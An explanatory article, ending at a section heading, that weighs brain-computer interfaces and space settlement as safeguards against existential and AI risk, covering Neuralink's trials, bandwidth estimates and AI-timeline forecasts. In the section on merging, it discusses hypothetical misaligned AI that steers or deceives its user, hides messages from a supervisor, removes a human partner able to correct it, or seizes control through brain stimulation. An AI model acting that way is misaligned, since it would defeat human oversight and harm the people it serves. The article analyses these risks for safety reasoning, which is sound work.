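# Brain-Computer Interfaces and Space Settlement as Protection against Existential and AI Risk

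## What is claimed, and how such a claim can be tested

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. Some BCIs are surgically implanted and others are worn on the head. Space settlement means people living permanently off Earth, on Mars, on the Moon or in orbit. The two fields share almost no engineering, but prominent backers of each defend it as a way to protect humanity. Elon Musk started the implant company Neuralink so that people could keep up with artificial intelligence, and his rocket company, SpaceX, presents life on other worlds as insurance against disaster on Earth. In *Elon Musk's new venture seeks to allow us to add extra memory* (2017), the philosopher Peter Singer attributed to Musk's companies "a single overarching aim: to safeguard the future of our species".

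Such a claim can be false even if the technology works. An implant may let a paralysed man type, and a rocket may land on Mars, without making human extinction any less likely.

### The risks in question

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition most writers use, calls a risk existential if its bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest example, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify, even if it killed few people. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Shelters and settlements are meant to let some people survive and recover from a disaster that would otherwise cause extinction.

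AI risk is the part of existential risk that comes from advanced AI, especially AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people.

Nobody can measure AI risk, so the available numbers are opinions. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%. These figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The report also gives weaknesses of the sample: about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies,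 who publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records about a milder event, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave an AI catastrophe on that scale a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid case, the panel put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

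Subtracting one median from the other leaves roughly five percentage points for nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and everything else. A backup settlement that worked perfectly against those dangers but did nothing about AI could address at most those five points, and many of the catastrophes it covered would leave billions of people alive anyway. The median expert attributes two-thirds of global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, but only about 30% if it progresses slowly. The value of a Mars settlement therefore depends partly on how fast AI progresses, even for someone who expects the settlement to give no protection against AI.

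### What a brain-computer interface does

A BCI that records, or "reads", picks up signals from the brain, which software decodes into something usable, such as cursor movements. Many devices do only this. A BCI that stimulates, or "writes", sends signals into the brain, usually as small electric currents that make nerve cells fire.

A device can read much more from the brain if it is surgically implanted. Electrodes on the scalp, or a headset that shines near-infrared light through the skull, pick up the blurred activity of large numbers of cells together, because scalp, fat and bone lie in the way. Recording from individual neurons requires an implant, but not every implant can do it. A sheet of electrodes laid on the surface of the brain resolves detail no finer than a few millimetres. Electrodes placed among the cells resolve finer detail, but they require an operation, and the tissue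 tends to reject them over time.

Neuron counts also need careful interpretation. A device could record a hundred thousand neurons inside one cubic millimetre and miss the rest of the brain. The count alone does not determine bandwidth, the rate in bits per second at which information passes between brain and machine, because bandwidth also depends on how much meaning the software can extract from the signals.

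Doctors have used such implants since 1998 to let paralysed patients move a cursor by thought. Singer observed that the implants restore a lost function but do not take anyone beyond the abilities of a healthy person. He thought that achieving what Musk wanted would require major scientific breakthroughs, and that rules on human experiments would make it hard even to try.

In 2021 the researcher Robert Long, drawing on an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg, distinguished three ways BCIs might affect AI risk. People who argue about the subject often shift from one to another.

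Enhancement means raising human cognitive ability above its normal range. A BCI might add a new sense, or improve memory or reasoning. The connection to AI risk is indirect, since enhanced people would still have to do something useful with their ability, such as solving alignment sooner.

Merging with AI means coupling people and AI so closely that they act as one system. Proponents hope that no separate AI would then be left to come into conflict with humanity. This is the most ambitious and least specified of the proposals. Long hoped to clarify what a merge would involve, and a reader who later searched found little written on how one would take place.

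Long's last category is aid to alignment, in which a BCI records how people react, judge or reason without changing their abilities. Developers use the recordings as extra training data, so that an AI system learns more about human thought and values than it would from text alone.

Enhancement, merging and alignment aid need very different hardware. The first two need devices that write to the brain as well as read from it, and Long expected both to require breakthroughs in implantation and materials. Alignment aid needs only devices that read, perhaps only non-surgical ones, although Long was unsure how much detail the recordings would need. Evidence that one of the three would work is therefore poor evidence for the others, and a better implant for typing does little to show that a person and an AI could act as one.

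### What a base in space lacks

People have lived in orbit for decades, but the International Space Station is a base that depends on supply ships. If the ships stopped, its crew would have to leave or die. A self-sufficient settlement would survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth. It would have to make its own air, water, food, energy, spare parts and medicines, and the machines that produce them. Only a settlement of that kind could outlast Earth indefinitely. A base with a thousand residents and a two-year store of parts would last about two years after supplies stopped.

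The closest thing to a trial of the closed habitat such a settlement needs is Biosphere 2 in Arizona, a sealed structure of about three acres stocked with plants, animals and soil, where eight people lived for two years from September 1991. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) recounts that oxygen fell over sixteen months from 20.9% of the air to 14.5%, until crew members struggled with stairs and simple arithmetic. Bacteria feeding on over-rich soil were consuming the oxygen, and staff outside had to truck in liquid oxygen and pump it into the building. Trees grew too weak to hold themselves up because no wind had stressed them. The experiment is more than thirty years old, and its designers wanted a miniature Earth, rainforest included, which no sensible Mars colony would copy. But the crew had sunlight, outside power and a rescue team nearby. William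 Dempster, the project's chief engineer, told Nick D and Rob S that having to supply energy and all external conditions as well would make the problem "orders of magnitude more challenging".

Advocates make two separate claims for settling space. The older one is that a settlement would be a backup. If a catastrophe happened despite efforts to prevent it, and efforts to protect civilisation at large also failed, a few thousand people elsewhere would survive with enough knowledge and equipment to grow and eventually rebuild. Singer lists the dangers Musk had in mind as climate change, nuclear war, bioterrorism and asteroid impact, and distance helps against all of them.

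The other claim is that a settlement would offer an escape from AI. It also assumes that a hostile AI on Earth could not or would not follow people to another planet. Unlike an asteroid, a capable AI might pursue survivors if it had reason to, so evidence for the backup claim does not support the escape claim. Nick D and Rob S mention a rogue AI in passing as one of the few cases in which a colony off Earth might survive and shelters on Earth would not.

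### Five questions for any such project

1. Which catastrophe does the project address? "Existential risk" is too broad an answer, since a colony that would survive an asteroid may be useless against AI, and an implant that helps with AI does nothing about asteroids.
2. By what mechanism would it help? There has to be a chain of steps from the device to the averted loss, with each step stated clearly enough to doubt. "Faster communication with computers" is only the start of one.
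3. Would it arrive in time? For a settlement the date that matters is the day it could survive alone, which may come decades after the first landing. For brain data it is the day developers can train on the data, which has to precede the dangerous system.
4. Does something cheaper do the same? Money and talent carry an opportunity cost, the risk reduction they would have bought elsewhere. A settlement competes with bunkers, and BCI research with ordinary alignment research.
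5. What new dangers does it bring? A channel that writes to the brain is also a channel for manipulation, and a rocket fleet that can move settlers can move weapons.

Four of the five questions can be combined in one formula. Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe without the project, *t* the chance that the project is ready before it, *m* the chance that a ready project averts the permanent loss, and *d* the risk that the project itself adds. The net reduction in risk is roughly *p* × *t* × *m* − *d*. With invented figures of 2% for *p* and 50% each for *t* and *m*, the project would reduce risk by half a percentage point before subtracting *d*, and a *d* of half a point would cancel that benefit. To address the fifth question, about alternatives, one divides the net reduction by the project's cost and compares the result with what the same money could do elsewhere.

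Real inputs are far less precise. Nick D and Rob S ask whether spending five billion dollars on asteroid defence would save humanity in 1% of possible futures or only reduce the damage in 0.001% of them, a thousandfold difference, and they have no way to tell. The formula is more useful for finding a project's weaknesses. Because the factors multiply, a project with almost no chance of being ready has almost no value, however good its mechanism.

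### How soon the AI danger might come

Forecasters disagree about AI by decades, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. The narrowest in common use is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, defines this in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. A superhuman AI researcher is one that the company would prefer, working alone, to the best human research team in the world working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that milestone in the same group's 10 November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, along with "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

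*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI Impacts asked its respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

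| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
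| AI Impacts, December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |

The November revision rests largely on one report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR examined the developer Anthropic from the inside and estimated that it was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even under their most aggressive forecast, which was less than three months old, the chance of this had been below 4%. They published quickly and said that modelling errors were possible.

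Critics dispute different steps in the argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this is evidence for the next step, because a superhuman AI researcher might still lack data from every field outside AI, a problem METR's report does not address. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, whereas extrapolation from benchmarks implies tasks more than thirty times as long. His figures and METR's can both be right, since a system that is reliable only on short tasks may still speed up research if it does enough of them. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat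 under 50%.

There are also reasons to distrust the late dates. The institute's panel answered before METR's report appeared. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions and found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI progress most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2042 to 2098, a difference AI Impacts could not fully explain.

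So a project has two quite different deadlines. A project that needs until 2045 to work would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right, but five years early by the panel's median. The early dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. A pause would give slow projects more time, so anyone who wants a settlement or a brain interface ready before advanced AI has a reason to want a pause too.

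## Neuralink: a faster link between brains and AI

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. The company tests its implants on people who have lost the use of their limbs or their speech, and he treats that medical work as the first stage of a larger project. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reported that, at the company's public presentation in July 2019, he described its purpose as curing important diseases "and ultimately to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI". He has given his reasons piecemeal, in interviews over ten years, but their order has hardly changed.

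### Musk's argument

Musk starts from the claim that AI will surpass people. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said in 2018 that digital intelligence would obviously exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin". He compared humanity's prospects with those of other primates, which *Homo sapiens* pushed into small habitats and zoos after becoming much smarter than them. In a later interview, summarised in Népszava's *Elon Musk*, he expected AI to exceed all human intelligence within five years. Returning to the primate comparison, he found it hard to imagine a chimpanzee in charge. In September 2026 he told 央视财经 (2026), the finance channel of Chinese state television, that he saw a 90% chance of prosperity and a 10% risk that AI replaces people.

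Musk next argues that human output is too slow. In 2016 he told Sam Altman, then president of the start-up funder Y Combinator and now the backer of a rival brain-interface company, that phones, computers and email already form a digital layer of each person. This layer makes people "effectively superhuman", he said, but only a narrow channel connects it to the brain (Altman, 2016, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*). In the September 2026 interview, he said that human output peaks at about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business-news report, quotes him as saying that an AI communicating with a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He added that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines.

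An implant with enough bandwidth would make the AI an extension of its user. Musk models this on the brain, in which the limbic system, which he describes as the seat of instinct, and the cortex, which does the thinking, sometimes disagree but generally work well together. He says he has met nobody who wants to be rid of either. AI would become a further layer, making the person an "AI human symbiote". In 2017, Fortune reported his tweet that the aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other". In a 2019 speech covered by the technology magazine Verdict, he said that a high-bandwidth interface would let people "go along for the ride".

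The last step is to make the link widely available. Musk told Altman that if anyone who wants the link can have it, nobody needs to fear an evil dictator AI, "because we are the AI, collectively". In 2018 he said this would democratise intelligence, which governments and large corporations would otherwise hold in purely digital form. He did not claim the plan was certain to work, and said in 2016 that it was the best outcome he could think of but that somebody else might find a better one.

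Over the years Musk has applied these steps to different dangers. In 2016 he worried more that a dictator or an intelligence agency would steal a powerful AI than that an AI would turn on people of its own accord from the start. In 2018 he spoke of an existential threat from AI itself. In 2019 he said people would fall behind "even in a benign AI scenario", and in September 2026 he again began with an AI that is friendly and willing to serve. A faster link might well help someone get more out of a friendly AI, but falling behind one may not be an existential catastrophe. If the AI's goals conflict with human interests, the link would have to change those goals or who controls the AI, which extra speed alone does not do.

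### What the implants can do

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received the first Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Arbaugh, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the device does. It reads the brain activity produced when Arbaugh tries to move his hand and sends the result wirelessly to an ordinary computer.

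Neuralink reported 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiasts' digest of the company's announcements. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, a page from the London hospital group that operated on them, confirms seven British recipients, all implanted between October and December 2025. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) relays a less trustworthy figure of 26 from a June 2026 social-media post. Either way, the company is behind its own schedule. According to the fan-run tracker ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, Neuralink showed investors a plan for 11 recipients in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but the actual numbers were 3 and 16. The plan called for another 79 in 2026 and 499 in 2027.

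The trials have medical aims. PRIME in the United States and its Canadian and British counterparts test whether the implant and the surgical robot are safe and whether paralysed people can control a computer by thought. CONVOY tests control of a robotic arm. VOICE aims to turn intended speech into text or a synthetic voice. The company has no trial in healthy people, and as of late October 2026 no regulator had approved any of its devices for general use.

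Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. In the usual test, the user clicks whichever square of a grid lights up. Clicking the right square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, so one correct click every second would score about 10 bits per second. Mistakes lower the score. Able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one, named Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, each assigned a letter.

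These are large gains for a paralysed person. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford University study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second with earlier implants wired to external equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* describes a man who used to play games with a stick in his mouth, "like a bird just pecking at an iPad", and now plays *GTA 6* by imagining finger taps and hand movements. But the best result so far matches that of a healthy person using a mouse, and the figures come from the company.

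Neuralink came closest yet to Musk's larger aim in the autumn of 2026, when its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a VOICE participant. They connected his implant to Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company, so that he could give spoken-style commands to a Grok agent that carries out computer tasks. He also telephoned his wife in a synthetic voice generated from his brain signals. *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), a report by the Polish technology site CHIP.pl, points out that these are prototypes tried with one person and that Neuralink has published no detailed data on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

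These systems only read from the brain, so Grok's replies still reach the man through his eyes and ears. Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, would write to the brain. Musk describes it as ready from an engineering standpoint, but the company was still waiting for permission to test it in people.

### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom had already argued against this route in 2014, in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. He was asking whether implants could produce minds far beyond the human level, a somewhat different question from whether they would make AI safer. niplav makes this point in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* against Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker on AI risk, who had cited the chapter as a reason to doubt that Neuralink would help with alignment. Bostrom's objections still bear on Musk's argument, which depends on healthy people gaining a great deal from an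 implant.

Surgery is the most obvious obstacle. Electrodes can shift, cause infection and bleeding, and impair thinking. Bostrom cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with stimulating implants did worse than comparable patients on verbal fluency and memory. Someone with a severe disability may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit. Kenneth Shepard, who researches BCIs at Columbia University, told Axios that regulators would weigh the risks and benefits in the same way. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence in Sydney, told Verdict he would be surprised if devices like Neuralink's ever won ethical approval for healthy people.

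In reply, Neuralink points to its safety record and says it has seen no serious adverse event caused by the device. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after the operation, and Musk later said 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, but the company changed its methods and reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 recipients. These results are encouraging for an early device. But only about twenty people have had the implant, for less than three years, so a complication that affects one recipient in fifty could easily have gone unseen. That rate would matter a great deal in an operation meant for everybody.

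Bostrom also doubted that an implant would give a healthy person anything that a screen and a microphone do not already provide. By his figure, the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. For output, he pointed out that an implant that picks up inner speech would do the job of a microphone with speech-recognition software. The Grok demonstration fits this description closely. It restores a lost ability to a man who cannot speak, while a healthy person can already talk to Grok. In October 2026 Musk predicted that the implant would eventually carry information faster than speech or typing. That would answer Bostrom's objection, but NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* rightly treats it as a long-term ambition.

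A deeper difficulty is the brain's own processing. Bostrom argued that sending in more data would not make anyone think faster unless the machinery that interprets the data also improved. Because that machinery is nearly the whole brain, he argued, replacing all of it would amount to building an artificial intelligence, which could then run outside the skull. Walsh told Verdict that vision alone takes up about a third of the brain, although people sometimes imagine that large areas are unused and available for new data.

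The best case for a direct link is that words convey ideas poorly, even though speech carries words well. The blogger Tim Urban made this case at great length in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), for which he interviewed Musk. A speaker has to compress an idea into words and the listener has to rebuild it, which loses much of the idea. If an implant could transmit the idea itself, two people, or a person and an AI, might understand each other far better than they can by talking.

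Bostrom also argued that brains lack the shared formats that let computers exchange files. Each brain develops its own way of representing a concept, depending on its genes, its history and chance, so no fixed table could match one person's neurons to another's. People use language because it gives them a shared code. A device that linked brains directly would have to translate between their private codes, and Bostrom thought building one was probably as hard as building human-level AI.

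This objection has weakened since 2014, because Neuralink's software learns each user's patterns from that user's own data and so does not need a universal format. But it learns patterns for movement and speech, where engineers can ask a participant to try to say a known word and match the signals to it. They have no known answer to match when the signals represent an idea someone has not yet put into words. Better AI may overcome that too, in which case very capable AI would arrive before the link that was meant to prepare people for it.

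### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, have since estimated how slowly people process information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) calculates the rate in bits per second for tasks that people perform as fast as they can. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 65 bits. One record holder did so in about five and a half seconds, at roughly 12 bits per second. Champions who memorise a shuffled pack of cards take in about 18 bits per second.

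Zheng and Meister estimated the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, while the senses collect roughly a billion. The cube and card examples are a particular problem for Musk's argument, because if slow fingers and tongues were the bottleneck, people should be much faster at tasks that consist of memorising, and they are not. Zheng and Meister suggested that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, since they predicted that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second either way.

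Critics think the figure leaves out most of what a nervous system does. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that it ignores the unconscious control of movement. Someone who trips and recovers adjusts dozens of muscles within a fraction of a second, using signals from the skin, joints and inner ear, and a count of keystrokes includes none of this. The criticism is fair for a claim about the whole brain, and it matters for Neuralink's robotic arm, which might use such signals. It helps Musk's argument less, because people do not use balance reflexes to tell an AI what they want.

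The number also depends on the method used to estimate it. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second. They accounted for less of the predictability of speech than Zheng and Meister did, because they considered only how well each syllable can be guessed from the previous syllable, and it is easier to guess from the whole sentence.

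| What the figure describes | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three volunteers with earlier implants, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Able-bodied people with a mouse | 8 to 10 | Neuralink, in Tesla North |
| One Neuralink participant, first week | Over 10 | Neuralink, in Tesla Mag |
| Deliberate human behaviour | About 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech in 17 languages | About 39 | Coupé and colleagues |
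| Peak human output | About 100 | Musk, in 每经网 |

In *Think Fast*, the rival company Paradromics claims a much higher rate for its own implant, more than 200 bits per second. The company got this figure by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from activity in the hearing region of the brain. This is evidence that an implant can carry far more than 10 bits per second when the brain is responding to sounds someone else has chosen, but it does not measure how fast a person can form intentions worth sending.

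Future trials could help settle the dispute. If Musk is right that the channel is the limit, practised users of better implants should become much faster than healthy people using keyboards and microphones. If Zheng and Meister are right, implant users should level off at around the speeds healthy people already reach. Both views are consistent with participants having only just matched the speed of a computer mouse.

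Even if Musk is entirely right on this point, his comparison with the tree would still mostly hold. If an implant raised human output a hundredfold, from his figure of 100 bits per second to 10,000, a machine that communicates at a trillion bits per second would still be a hundred million times faster.

### Whether merging would make an AI safer

The argument depends on more than bandwidth, since a perfect link to a dangerous AI might be worse than none. An essay by niplav, a pseudonymous writer who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, collects objections of this kind. It mostly assumes that a dangerous AI would be a maximiser, a system that pursues some goal as far as it can.

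niplav's basic complaint is that nobody has explained what merging would consist of. The essay tries out several meanings. An AI might propose outcomes and use a person's reactions, read through an implant, as its measure of success. People with implants might take over the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave short-term work to the machine. Or a person might be able to overrule the AI's actions directly. Each is at least a definite arrangement, but Musk has committed himself to none of them.

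Urban and Musk can reply that the merger need not start from a blueprint. People would begin by using AI as they use a phone, the connection would improve, and after some years they would experience the AI as part of themselves. The experience of Neuralink's participants offers a little support for this. They begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. Unlike a cursor, though, an AI could have its own goals and steer its user towards them while still feeling like part of the user, so the feeling of unity is poor evidence about who is in control. In niplav's view, the comparison with the limbic system fails for a similar reason, because the relationship between the two parts of the brain is unlike that between a cleverer optimiser and a weaker one with different goals. The two parts also depend on the same body,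 whereas an AI can run on other computers after its user dies.

niplav adds that most versions of merging amount to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's answers, inspect its workings and correct it. An implant might let the same person do so faster, but that will not help much if none of these methods makes an AI safe at normal speed. The extra speed could help if a sound method of supervision already exists but is too slow. For example, niplav mentions a supervisor who could follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and catch it hiding messages in its output, which somebody reading afterwards might miss.

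Even then the gain would be temporary, because the implant multiplies human speed by a fixed factor while AI keeps improving. If the implant makes people *k* times faster and AI's relevant ability doubles every *T* months, AI cancels the gain after *T* × log₂ *k* months.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an implant makes human supervisors ten times faster, far more than any device has done for a healthy person, and AI doubles every four months. A tenfold gain equals about 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10), so AI would cancel it in about 13 months. A hundredfold gain would last about 27 months. Each further tenfold improvement in the implant, however hard to achieve, would add another 13 months.

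Implants have also improved, but slowly. The best rate in the 2017 study was 3.7 bits per second, and the best that Neuralink reported in January 2026 was a little over 10, a doubling roughly every six years. Gaining 13 months might still be decisive at the right moment, for instance while a company was deciding whether a new system was safe to release, but the people making AI more powerful would have the same implants. niplav suggests that Neuralink might reserve them for organisations that work on alignment, but that policy would be hard to reconcile with Musk's promise of access for all.

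Once AI exceeds human ability at most of a task, the human slows the pair down. niplav expects that AI systems working without people would then outcompete those merged with them, because people think more slowly and the AI's increasingly alien concepts would have to be translated into human ones. The best answer is that people can remain in charge without matching the machine's speed. The VOICE participant gives Grok a short command and leaves the work to it, much as a company's owner directs employees who know more than the owner does. A law could also require human approval of important decisions. Both answers are reasonable, but neither needs an implant, since the user's talking speed matters less as AI becomes able to do more with a brief instruction.

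A misaligned AI would also have a reason to get rid of its human partner, because a person who can change its actions or goals is an obstacle to whatever it is trying to maximise. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser. The best reply for Musk's defenders is the second possibility, since an AI that only carries out limited tasks might have no drive to remove anybody. But such an AI would also pose less of the danger that merging is supposed to avert, and someone would first have to establish that it was that kind of system, which is itself an alignment problem.

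The most serious new danger comes from write access, the ability to stimulate neurons directly. People have long experience of resisting manipulation by speech, but nothing has prepared the brain for an adversary with this ability. niplav fears that a hostile AI could take control of its user and act in the world through that person. Limiting the connection to a small region might not be enough, because brain regions are connected to each other. Human attackers could exploit write access too, and Verdict notes that researchers have already shown how to hack pacemakers.

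As niplav accepts, an interface that only reads removes this danger, except that an AI could gain detailed knowledge of human psychology from the recordings. Neuralink's present implants are read-only, but they lack most of what Musk means by merging. The user speaks to the machine by thought and receives its answers on a screen, so the AI remains separate. It can still try to persuade or deceive the user by ordinary means. A device like Blindsight would come somewhat closer to merging but bring back some of the risk, since whoever controlled its signals would control what its user sees.

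niplav finished the exercise slightly more favourable to BCIs than before, raising a private estimate of their value for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still expected more from other work, such as research into how neural networks operate internally.

### Wide access

Musk's protection against a single dominant AI would require the link to reach a large share of humanity and give those people some control over the AI. An implant alone does not give them that control. The VOICE participant commands Grok through a service that Musk's company runs. The company can change, restrict or switch off the model, and a billion users with implants would be in the same position. Wide ownership of AI systems, or rules binding their owners, would spread power, and neither requires an implant. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics, said in Verdict that he preferred strong regulation to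 sticking "a lot of rubbish into our brains".

If AI exceeds all human intelligence within five years of 2026, as Musk forecasts, Neuralink has until about 2031 to connect people to it. Going from 26 recipients to a million by then would mean doubling the number every four months, and a million would still be only about one in eight thousand people worldwide. The total rose from 21 to 26 in the first half of 2026, if the unconfirmed count is right.

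Musk's earlier predictions give little reason to expect such a pace. *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017) reports that in April 2017 he hoped to have a product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years. In 2018 he said the device that would join people with AI was "on the order of a decade" away. In 2019 the company aimed to implant its first paralysed volunteers by the end of 2020, but the first implant did not take place until January 2024. In 2019, Walsh thought a neural link for healthy people was "many decades away".

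## Merge Labs: an AI developer invests in brain interfaces

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and has run it since 2019. He interviewed Musk about brain interfaces in 2016. His blog essay *The Merge* (2017) reaches the same conclusion as Musk, that people should join with AI. (It is unrelated to Vance's profile of Arbaugh, which has the same title.) Altman's reason was that two intelligent species on one planet would come into conflict, rather than that human output is slow.

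### Whether two species must fight

Altman expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain interfaces all to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first, because he thought science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. He wrote that two species will fight if both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species. He thought a merge was probably the best outcome available, since people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Without a merge, humanity might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

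Altman used "merge" loosely. People might plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot", and he thought the merge had already begun, because phones, social media feeds and search engines were shaping what people did, felt and thought. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile commentary, objects that being close to a chatbot is not merging with it. Altman's loose usage also makes his essay weaker support for implants, since some of what he counts as merging doesn't require them.

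The conflict Altman describes requires two parties who want the same thing when only one can have it. Being separate species isn't enough to cause it, since owls and oak trees don't fight each other. Nor does belonging to one species prevent it, since humans have fought each other for dominance throughout recorded history. A merged humanity would have a civil war instead of a war between species if it still contained people or machines who each wanted to rule.

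Altman had described the danger better two years earlier. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he wrote that an AI was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than through malice. Most goals could use resources that people are using now. He compared this to washing one's hands, which nobody does out of ill will towards bacteria. Such an AI need not care about being the dominant species, but it might seek control as a means to its goal, which is probably the most charitable reading of the 2017 essay. On that reading, the conflict comes from the AI's goal and the resources it consumes, so a merge helps only if it changes one or the other.

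Joining two parties can align their interests if each depends on the other, as with business partners who would both be ruined by a bankruptcy. An AI that can keep running without its user has no such reason to cooperate.

Altman's own experience suggests that the person's goals may change, rather than the AI's. He admitted to "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do" and said he had been badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. His behaviour shifted to suit the algorithms, while they kept the objectives their makers had given them. A closer connection might strengthen that effect. The team he hoped for would be safe because its members cared about each other, but niplav's objection applies here too, because an AI that cared about people would already be aligned.

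Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* defends the merge on different grounds. It expects humanity to "roll the dice", because the limits needed to prevent this would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It also expects people to struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they fuse with machines faster. This argument does not depend on two species fighting, and it is also more plausible, since people who understood more of what AI systems were doing could probably govern them better. But it requires an interface that improves understanding, whereas existing implants restore movement and speech.

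### An interface built on ultrasound

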